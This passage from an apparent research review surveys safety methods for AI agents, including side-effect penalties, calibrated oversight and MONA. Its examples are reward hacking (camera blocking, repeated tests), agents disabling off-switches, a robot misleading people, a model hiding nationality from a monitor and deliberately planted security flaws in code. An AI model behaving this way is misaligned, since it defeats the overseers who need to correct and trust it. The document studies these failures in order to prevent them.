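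People who knowingly give up options pose a harder problem. A family with a new baby can travel to fewer places, and Myers and colleagues warn that an empowering assistant might obstruct the decision to have a child. Counting goals doesn't solve this, because the formula gives a goal the same weight whether or not the person has it. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by what the assistant believes the person wants, but the assistant would then have to infer goals again and would sometimes get them wrong.

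Someone may also want an option that the robot expects to reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use either button too often or they depend on the robot too much. Heitzig and Potham also expect such a robot to mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would help them coordinate. A designer who wants people to be able to shut the robot down for any reason would have to add a separate rule.

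### Influence over things nobody cares about

Effective empowerment correlates closely with how well language-model agents perform tasks, but Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) acknowledge in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that optimising for empowerment can encourage gaming of the metric. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot can make one of two interfaces work.

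The first interface is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each of the three steps, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. The second interface lets the person reach one of the four goals at one of the steps, or no goal, which gives 13 histories and 3.7 bits. A robot maximising the person's empowerment therefore provides the switches, and the person can't reach any goal.

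Effective empowerment avoids this trap if the person ignores the switches, because switches that nobody flips carry no information. But it doesn't detect swapped controls. Suppose there are two goals, and an interface delivers the one the person aims for 90% of the time and otherwise delivers neither. If the robot swaps the two controls and the person keeps acting as before, they never get what they want, but their actions remain exactly as informative about the results. People would soon notice swapped controls that they used every day, so the danger is greatest for choices they make only once.

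Measuring whether people could reach their goals reveals both faults. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that high individual power guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, but that someone can have high empowerment without any power to reach their goals. But the goal-based measure depends on how the goals are listed. If eight positions in the fourth room count as separate goals, unlocking the door to that room adds 1.58 bits instead of 0.32, and a robot choosing between that door and another would favour the fourth room's door for no reason the person would recognise.

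## Testing actions against changed objectives and conditions

An assistant that protects people's options evaluates its actions against many goals at once. Other researchers apply a similar test to agents with an ordinary written reward, checking whether an action's results are still good when the objective or conditions change. For example, a robot that breaks a vase on the shortest route to a door does well on "reach the door" but badly on almost any objective that involves the vase. Varying the objective therefore reveals the damage, even if the original objective didn't mention vases. A designer can also vary the reward signal to find plans that depend on an error in the score, or vary the environment to find plans that fail when a rare hazard is present.

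### Attainable utility preservation

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. No designer would think to write a penalty for that. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which instead penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

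The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return on Rᵢ that the agent could still get after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the values for doing nothing makes the size of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. The agent never pursues the auxiliary rewards.

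Suppose the robot has two auxiliary rewards, one for keeping the vase on display and one for standing by the window. With invented numbers, its options are:

| Action | Task reward | Vase value | Window value | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Shortcut through the vase | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The values for doing nothing add up to 10, so the shortcut scores 1 − 0.7λ and the detour scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the scores are 0.53 and 0.73, so the robot takes the detour. If λ is below a third, it takes the shortcut and breaks the vase.

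The penalty counts gains in auxiliary value as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that has been switched off can't earn any auxiliary reward, so disabling the switch raises all the auxiliary values.

### Relative reachability

AUP builds on the penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). That penalty is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with a baseline state.

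A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would be the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, because breaking one already makes the return impossible. After breaking one, the agent would have no reason to avoid breaking more. Under relative reachability, the penalty rises with every vase broken, though by less each time. If every vase is either intact or broken and nothing else matters, breaking one makes half of all arrangements unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999, with the tenth vase adding only about 0.001.

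Under certain conditions, relative reachability is a special case of AUP with one auxiliary reward for each state. The exact version is much harder to compute because it compares every pair of states. Krakovna and her co-authors considered it intractable for anything more complex than small grids.

### Results on five grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, each designed around one side effect. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its evaluation score, but the agent did not observe this penalty. AUP used 30 auxiliary reward functions that assigned random numbers to states.

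| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then letting it break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

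As few as five random rewards were enough, even though they contained no information about crates, people or switches. Turner and colleagues explain this by a correlation between goals. A crate stuck in a corner is bad for any objective that favours states with the crate elsewhere, and a random reward favours some of those states. Preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals therefore tends to preserve the ability to pursue the right one.

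The AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting only one step, after which it could still disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step spent switched on, the two options are worth 250 and 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. If the agent instead simulates several idle steps in a row, it finds that doing nothing leads to shutdown, and the penalty rises to about 250.

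Turner later scaled AUP to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules, and reports no loss in task performance. He also describes avoiding side effects as a game in which a person tells the agent the real objective only after it has started acting. The agent's best strategy is to do well on average over the objectives the person might plausibly announce.

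### What counts as doing nothing

These penalties all compare the agent's situation with a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline creates additional incentives. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate two of these incentives with conveyor belts.

One obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt. Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. An agent with this baseline earned a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise have fallen off the belt and broken. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the penalty kept growing while the vase was intact. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

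The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized only once for moving the vase and has no reason to undo its work. AUP uses this stepwise baseline, which is why it succeeds in the vase test.

The stepwise baseline still fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. An agent driving on a winding road, for example, would crash if it let go of the wheel at any moment. It therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but then the designer has to define a safe default for every task.

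### Calibrated conservatism

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), Overman and Bayati adapt AUP to language-model agents. They identify three limitations of the original method: it needs the best achievable value of every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ, and puts no limit on how often the agent causes harm.

Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, works as follows:

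1. The main agent gives each candidate action a utility U(a). The candidates always include a conservative baseline a₀, such as deferring to a person.
2. Several overseers, which can be small language models, give each candidate a score qᵢ(a). The penalty is Δ(a) = Σ|qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.
3. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a).
4. It observes the resulting loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and η is a step size.

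Any score can be used in place of an optimal value, which closes the first gap. Step 4 closes the second. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, so λ holds steady only if 1 action in 20 is harmful.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After n actions, λ has changed by η times (total loss − nα), so

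average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηn).

Now let λ̄ be a level at which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, so that the system always chooses the baseline. If the baseline is harmless, λ falls whenever it is at or above λ̄, and it can never exceed λ̄ + η. The average loss is therefore at most

α + [(λ̄ − initial λ)/η + 1] / n.

If λ̄ is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/n, which is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 1 point after 1,100. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

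Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, using a different amount of effort for each patch. Half the time, they told it to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model, each given only four files from the project as context. The low-effort patch was the baseline.

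| Rule | Chosen patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of harm stay close to the targets because the system learned after every choice whether the patch contained a flaw, so we can infer little about the overseers from them. In an additional test, a single overseer was enough to keep the rate near the target. The quality of the overseers mainly affects how much useful work the system keeps, and the system kept little of it. At a 5% target, it gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate low effort from high effort. The share of problems solved also includes flawed patches that passed the project's tests.

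The method did better on a text adventure with ethical choices. At a 15% target, it cut avoidable violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps and earned about the same reward as an unconstrained agent.

In ordinary use, someone would have to discover the harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the bound loosens only slightly if reports of harm arrive a limited number of steps late or contain random errors. A flaw that nobody finds is worse, because the system counts it as a success and lowers λ.

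### Training against a set of rewards

Whereas AUP varies goals that the agent isn't meant to pursue, reward-robust training varies the task reward itself, which it assumes is written slightly wrong. The designer defines a set of plausible rewards around the written one, and the agent maximises its return under whichever reward in the set is worst for it. Unlike a posterior over the true reward, the set doesn't assign probabilities to its members.

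If the set of possible rewards is too broad, the agent prepares for absurd ones and becomes too cautious. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* therefore also tests a narrower set, which contains only weighted sums of known features such as speed and commuting time. A designer can read the resulting worst-case weights to see which features the policy neglects. But the narrower version did worse when the test rewards included features left out of the training set, whereas the broader version's performance barely dropped.

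A set of reward functions can also contain many duplicates. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions that lead to the same place. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 favour the first action by 0.5, and so do rewards of 0.6 and 0.1. Potential-based shaping changes rewards in exactly this way. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Liu, Summa and colleagues found that the search for the worst reward wastes many of its steps moving between such duplicates. They keep one reward function from each group of duplicates and prove that this leaves the best achievable worst-case return unchanged.

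On eight simulated tasks, including walking robots, Atari games and a robotic hand, removing the duplicates raised average returns on the original reward by 18% with one kind of reward set and 39% with another. The researchers also disturbed the reward during training, so that walking backwards was sometimes rewarded, and then scored the robots on walking forwards. A large disturbance cut a two-legged robot's return from 3,386 to −188. The standard robust method did worse, at −260, and both returns were too low for the robot to be useful.

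Random faults in the reward signal, such as a sensor misreading or a wrong score from a tired annotator, are easier to handle because they leave a pattern. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) divide the range of rewards into intervals and train a network to predict how often each interval occurs in a given situation. If each interval is 2 wide and the agent receives 7.4 where rewards usually fall two intervals lower, the method subtracts 4 and corrects the reward to 3.4. It achieved the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

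This works only if the correct reading is the most common one. In the boat race, the score recorded every target correctly, so there was no noise to remove. The designers had chosen the wrong thing to count.

### Changing the agent or its surroundings

A policy can also fail because it is used in different conditions from those it was trained in. Researchers usually test for this by changing the environment, as when they moved the single-goal robots' target objects. But developers often change the agent too, by compressing it to save money.

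Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, found that agents trained by reinforcement learning perform poorly when perturbed. A small language model completed 57% of its tasks on a simulated shopping site, but only 2.3% after the researchers removed 20% of the channels in some of its internal layers.

The researchers then added random noise to these channels during training, with less noise on the channels that affected performance most. The resulting agent completed 60% of tasks when intact and 12.4% after the same cut. It also coped better when its weights were rounded to 6 bits, a change it had not met in training, completing 55.7% of tasks compared with 45.2% for the ordinary agent. The noise helped only when it was carefully controlled. Adding equal noise to every channel was worse than adding none, and that agent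 completed only 0.3% of tasks after the cut. The benefit was also limited, as every version on the shopping site fell below 10% with 4-bit weights.

### Why the average hides rare harm

When a designer varies the conditions, the agent gets a distribution of results and needs a rule for judging it. The usual rule is to take the mean. This works poorly for tail risk, the danger from rare and very bad results, because many small gains can outweigh one disaster.

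Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. Deleting files immediately earns 1 in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% it destroys something important and earns −4. Checking first always earns 0.4. The means are 0.5 and 0.4, so an ordinary agent learns to delete without checking. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) argues that most users would prefer the agent that checks. It replaces the mean with the pessimistic average that Hahami and colleagues derived, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], but applies it to the possible results of one policy instead of the possible scores of one answer. With β = 1, deleting immediately is worth −1.76 and checking first is still worth 0.4.

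### Why larger penalties failed

With GRPO, we can't simply keep the mean and give the disaster a lower reward, because GRPO doesn't use raw rewards. It runs the same request several times, subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With raw rewards, changing the disaster's reward from −4 to −6 in the disk example would be enough to favour checking.

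In one example, six of eight runs act directly and earn 1, one checks first and earns 0.8, and one acts directly and causes harm, earning −4. After rescaling by the group's mean and standard deviation, the harmful run's reward becomes −2.64. If the designer makes the penalty eight times larger, the harmful run earns −32, but the standard deviation grows almost as much, so the rescaled reward is −2.65. The run that checked still scores below the six that acted directly without causing harm. In groups without a harmful run, the larger penalty has no effect.

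Tail-aware post-training (TAP) also rescales the rewards, but then weights each run by e^(−2z), where z is its rescaled reward. In the group above, the harmful run gets 98% of the total weight, compared with 12.5% if all runs counted equally. The order of these steps matters because the differences between raw rewards shrink as training makes the runs more alike, so the same weighting applied to raw rewards would gradually approach an ordinary mean.

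Dong and colleagues tested this on SafeTask, a set of 1,295 office tasks in which every request is harmless but a hidden hazard is occasionally present. The table shows how often three small open models caused harm when a hazard was present.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
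| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Ordinary training made every model more dangerous, and the larger penalties did not return any of them to its original level of harm. A version of GRPO with an explicit limit on the rate of harm did little better, with a harm rate of 97% to 99%. TAP lowered harm without making the models refuse work, and they still completed 94% to 99% of tasks when no hazard was present.

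TAP generally did better than the alternatives, but all three models still caused harm in more than half of the hazardous cases. With OLMo, TAP did slightly worse than simply telling the untrained model to check before changing or deleting data, which led to harm in 80.0% of those cases. TAP did much better on a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, where checking carries a small fee. It reduced Qwen's violation rate from 31.2% to zero, while GRPO raised it to 86.3%.

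### Too much caution, or the wrong kind

A strong enough penalty stops an agent from doing anything. In the AUP grids, reaching the goal ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. Finishing therefore incurred a penalty of exactly λ and left a net reward of 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is sensible if the designer can watch for side effects while lowering λ, but the right setting differs between tasks.

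Even at the right setting, penalising gains discourages some desirable changes. An agent that repairs a bridge, for example, makes many other goals easier and is penalised for each of them. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their off-switch test, however, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch when the baseline was a world in which they had never acted. A designer who wants helpful changes and a working off-switch would need some way to distinguish helpful gains from those that come from disabling the switch.

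The success of random auxiliary rewards may also depend on the grids, where each random reward covered complete states, including the positions of the crate and the person. If a household robot's auxiliary rewards depended only on its own position, it would not be penalized for breaking the vase unless the pieces blocked its path. Turner and colleagues expect that agents with a partial view of the world would do better with a few relevant goals, such as handling vases or cleaning. But the designer then has to guess what matters, which random rewards seemed to avoid.

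The same difficulty limits tests that vary the conditions. Dong and colleagues put the hidden hazard into 40% of training episodes so that the models would have enough examples to learn from, then adjusted the weights to match its true frequency. A developer can do that only for hazards that someone has thought to simulate. Calibrated oversight doesn't need a simulation, but it raises λ only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which a developer would need to check individual actions before the agent takes them.

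## Rewarding approval or imitation instead of outcomes

An agent tested against changed objectives or conditions can still use any method it finds to get a high score. Some researchers want to score the agent's actions during training instead, based on whether an overseer endorses each one or a skilled person would have taken it. They argue that this removes the agent's incentive to find strategies that nobody foresaw.

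### Judging the action

A consequentialist objective scores an agent only on outcomes, however it reached them. A person rating each manoeuvre in the boat race would have marked the boat down as soon as it began circling the lagoon, whatever its score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a theorem about the danger of optimising such objectives strongly. There is also a simpler argument, based on what people can understand.

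In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the reward in Go is exactly right. But when a reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy could be a discovery or could exploit an error, and people may be unable to tell which. Developers usually correct a reward after noticing bad behaviour, so they can't fix an error that nobody notices. *MONA* therefore proposes restricting the agent to strategies that its overseer understands.

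Paul Christiano described a similar idea, the approval-directed agent, in 2014. For each possible action, the agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate it after long thought, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Supporters expect mistakes in this set-up to be mild. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does mediocre work, but it has no goal that conflicts with the overseer's.

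The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, and rates crossing as before, the agent takes the detour.

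### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises r(s, a) plus all the rewards it expects later. Under MONA it maximises only

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, as usual.
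2. Each action receives its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The overseer must not base the approval on what the action actually led to.
3. The software cuts the attempt into separate episodes of one action each.
4. The training algorithm updates the policy on each episode separately, so the reward for one action never reinforces an earlier one.

Ordinary training lets later rewards reinforce earlier actions. This is how an agent learns to plan, but it can also learn a first step whose only use is to make a later score easier to fake. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval.

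### Writing the tests, then the code

In one of their experiments, the agent first reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, then writes code that has to pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover, and this score has a weight of 0.1.

Suppose the problem is to sort a list. The agent could write ten different tests, or repeat one test in which the list is already in order. Code that returns the list unchanged passes the repeated test every time. The code scores below are invented.

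| Tests | Test score | Code score | Total in ordinary training | Score MONA uses for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sorted list, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten different lists | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training reinforces the repeated test because it leads to a higher total. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer it. If the overseer also checked coverage and cut the repeated test's score to 0.03, MONA would favour the varied tests, but ordinary training would still favour the repeated one, by 1.03 to 0.9, because the second step is worth ten times as much as the first.

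After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent repeated a sorted list ten times and returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more training reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the underlying model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

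### Loans and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time and cash flow 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

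The MONA agent reached roughly that level, and the ordinarily trained agent exceeded it. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, performance fell sharply for the ordinary agent but not for the MONA agent.

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality but almost never found one. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded these mentions instead, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training.

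The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4 × 4 grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the original researchers' released data:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
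|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment that uses no neural network, but did not repeat the full training behind these figures. The original team also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as keep it from discovering one. A fourth experiment, in which bidders could have colluded in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

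### Approval that depends on results

MONA loses its protection if approval depends on what the action achieves. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to that tone.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is very restrictive, so they generally prefer that the overseer judge how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. Delegating this forecast to a prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without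 revealing why. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the real task and copies its rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

If an agent takes ten actions that together mislead its overseer, and the overseer waits until the end to evaluate them, the overseer will approve all ten. Overseers will still be tempted to wait for results, because the value of an action such as sending an email may be unclear until someone replies.

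*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition for step-by-step scores to preserve the behaviour that is best for the final outcome. The scores, added up over the task, must always rank the best action strictly above any worse one. A designer who trusts the outcome score would want this, but if a hack earns the highest outcome score, step scores that meet the condition favour the hack too. The paper also warns that a score based only on the latest step can leave out earlier evidence. An overseer who judges actions in isolation runs the same risk.

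### Imitation and early experience

Imitation learning uses neither outcome scores nor approval. It trains the agent to give a high probability to whatever an expert did in each situation, with the same logarithmic loss that developers use for reward models. The agent has no score to inflate, but it never sees what follows a mistake, so a small error can lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

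Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add the agent's own mistakes to the training data, still without a reward. The work first appeared in October 2025. At each point in a demonstration, the agent tries several alternatives to the expert's action and records what happens. The researchers use these records in two ways:

- In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict the result of each action, such as the error message after an invalid date, and then imitates the expert.
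- In self-reflection, the model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce the explanation followed by the action. For instance, it might note that a $30 shirt breaks a $20 budget.

Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks with all three models tested. The table shows success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five of the benchmarks.

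| Benchmark | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

On WebShop, the new methods beat imitation learning on the full set of demonstrations while using an eighth of them. They also improved performance on unfamiliar versions of three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues present the method as preparation for reinforcement learning and did not test for reward hacking. The expert's action is the target throughout, so the agent would also learn any bad habits in the demonstrations.

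### Predicting the verdict of hindsight

Another proposal is to have a model predict which action people will consider best in hindsight, and have the agent take that action. Developers would train the model on questions and answers, including questions that people could answer only later, so that it could learn more than the people teaching it know. The proposal offers an argument but no experiments, and it relies on models that keep learning after training, which it describes as an unsolved problem.

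The argument is that supervised training changes a model to fit recorded answers and gives it no way to change the world to fit its predictions. Errors in the data should therefore make the agent less competent without giving it a goal that conflicts with human goals.

One suggested check is to ask the model whether a card will be a heart, then put down the queen of hearts if it answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". A model that picks the answer most likely to come true says "yes", because "yes" is certain to be right and "no" is right three times in four. According to the proposal, a pure predictor would say "no". But a pure predictor that expected itself to say "yes" would also be right to say "yes", so the test doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of model.

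The same circularity causes a more serious problem. If an action would persuade people that it had been the best one, predicting that verdict leads the agent to take the action, which makes the prediction true. The proposed remedy is to train on examples such as a game with an exploitable bug, where the recorded best action is to play fairly. Several earlier versions of the model would vet new examples. Nobody knows whether this training would generalise. Judgements made in hindsight also depend on results, and this dependence brought hacking back in the loan experiment.

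### Gaming the overseer

Agents can exploit approval too. MONA still gives an agent an incentive to make its current action look good, and a chatbot can do this in a single step by flattering its user. In the coding experiment, an agent could also write the expected outputs directly into its program at the second step. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step tricks are usually easier to detect, and they advise designers to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. These steps might have to be extremely short for a very capable agent.

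Critics also doubt that approval differs much from reward. An overseer who approves of whatever seems likely to gather the most berries gives the agent the same reasons to acquire land and power as a reward for berries would. Defenders answer that the overseer would object if the agent tried to seize power. This is an advantage over an automatic berry count, but only if the overseer recognises the attempt. Training an agent on short-term feedback also doesn't guarantee that it will have only short-term aims, since it may have acquired long-term ones elsewhere in its training.

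### How much performance it costs

An overseer can approve only what it understands, so approval may limit how good the agent can become. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to find Move 37, and they don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes they consider fixable. They also prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the agent's action, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step. The agent is therefore not simply limited to the overseer's own skill. Judging a plan is also often easier than inventing one, and other AI systems could help the overseer.

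Researchers have used only a few tasks to measure how much rewarding approval reduces performance. In Camera Dropbox, perfect approval barely reduced it. Heath replaced perfect approval with two simple learned models, which estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to do the task or to hack. Heath also ran most settings only once.

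In the loan experiment, MONA lost only the reward that came from using nationality, as the designers intended. Zhang and colleagues trained agents by imitation with early experience, then found that further training on task rewards raised their scores on WebShop, ALFWorld and a question-answering benchmark. Those tasks have reliable rewards, so the comparison shows how much performance an agent loses without outcome rewards but not how much safety it might gain. None of these experiments tested a task where the overseer couldn't understand the best legitimate strategy.

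## How much optimisation an imperfect objective can bear

Approval and imitation reduce performance somewhat, as do most other alternatives to maximising a reward. That loss is justified only if designers can't make a reward accurate enough to maximise safely. Defenders of written and learned rewards expect careful drafting and plenty of feedback to make them accurate enough. Critics reply that more capable agents need more accurate rewards, and that eventually no one could supply the accuracy required. Theorists have turned the critics' argument into theorems, and experimenters have measured how much optimisation learned rewards withstand, though mostly with small models.

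### Two baselines

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a March 2026 paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, considers a designer who chooses a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and maximises the proxy. An outcome here is a whole course of future events, with a true reward between −1 and 1.

The theory compares the agent with two baselines:

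- The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best expected true reward from a fully capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to anyone's preferences. Such a robot might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary scoring of its camera images.

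Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. The danger therefore comes from competent agents, since an incompetent agent stays near the contemporary value.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could patch either fault after spotting it, but there may be too many possible faults to list in advance.

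### How many bits a safe proxy needs

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward. If performance is at or above the threshold V, then

information ≥ KL(V‖ε) / p.

KL(V‖ε) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The baseline ε is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

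Take V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million. The divergence is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

and dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits.

A proxy may need much more information if its designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. As a simplified case, suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy scores highest. For that outcome to be safe half the time, the proxy must contain an average of at least 2.33 bits of information about each group. The groups are independent and the designer has to cover them all, so the total is at least 2.33 million bits.

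The total in this example is large but not impossible to supply, at about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Supplying it through comparisons would be slow. Each answer carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far higher. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one is. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about 6.6 bits are enough to specify a safe one. The requirement is enormous only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or attainability is far below one in a million. Either could be true of a highly capable agent in the real world, but the paper estimates neither from data.

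### What the theorem assumes

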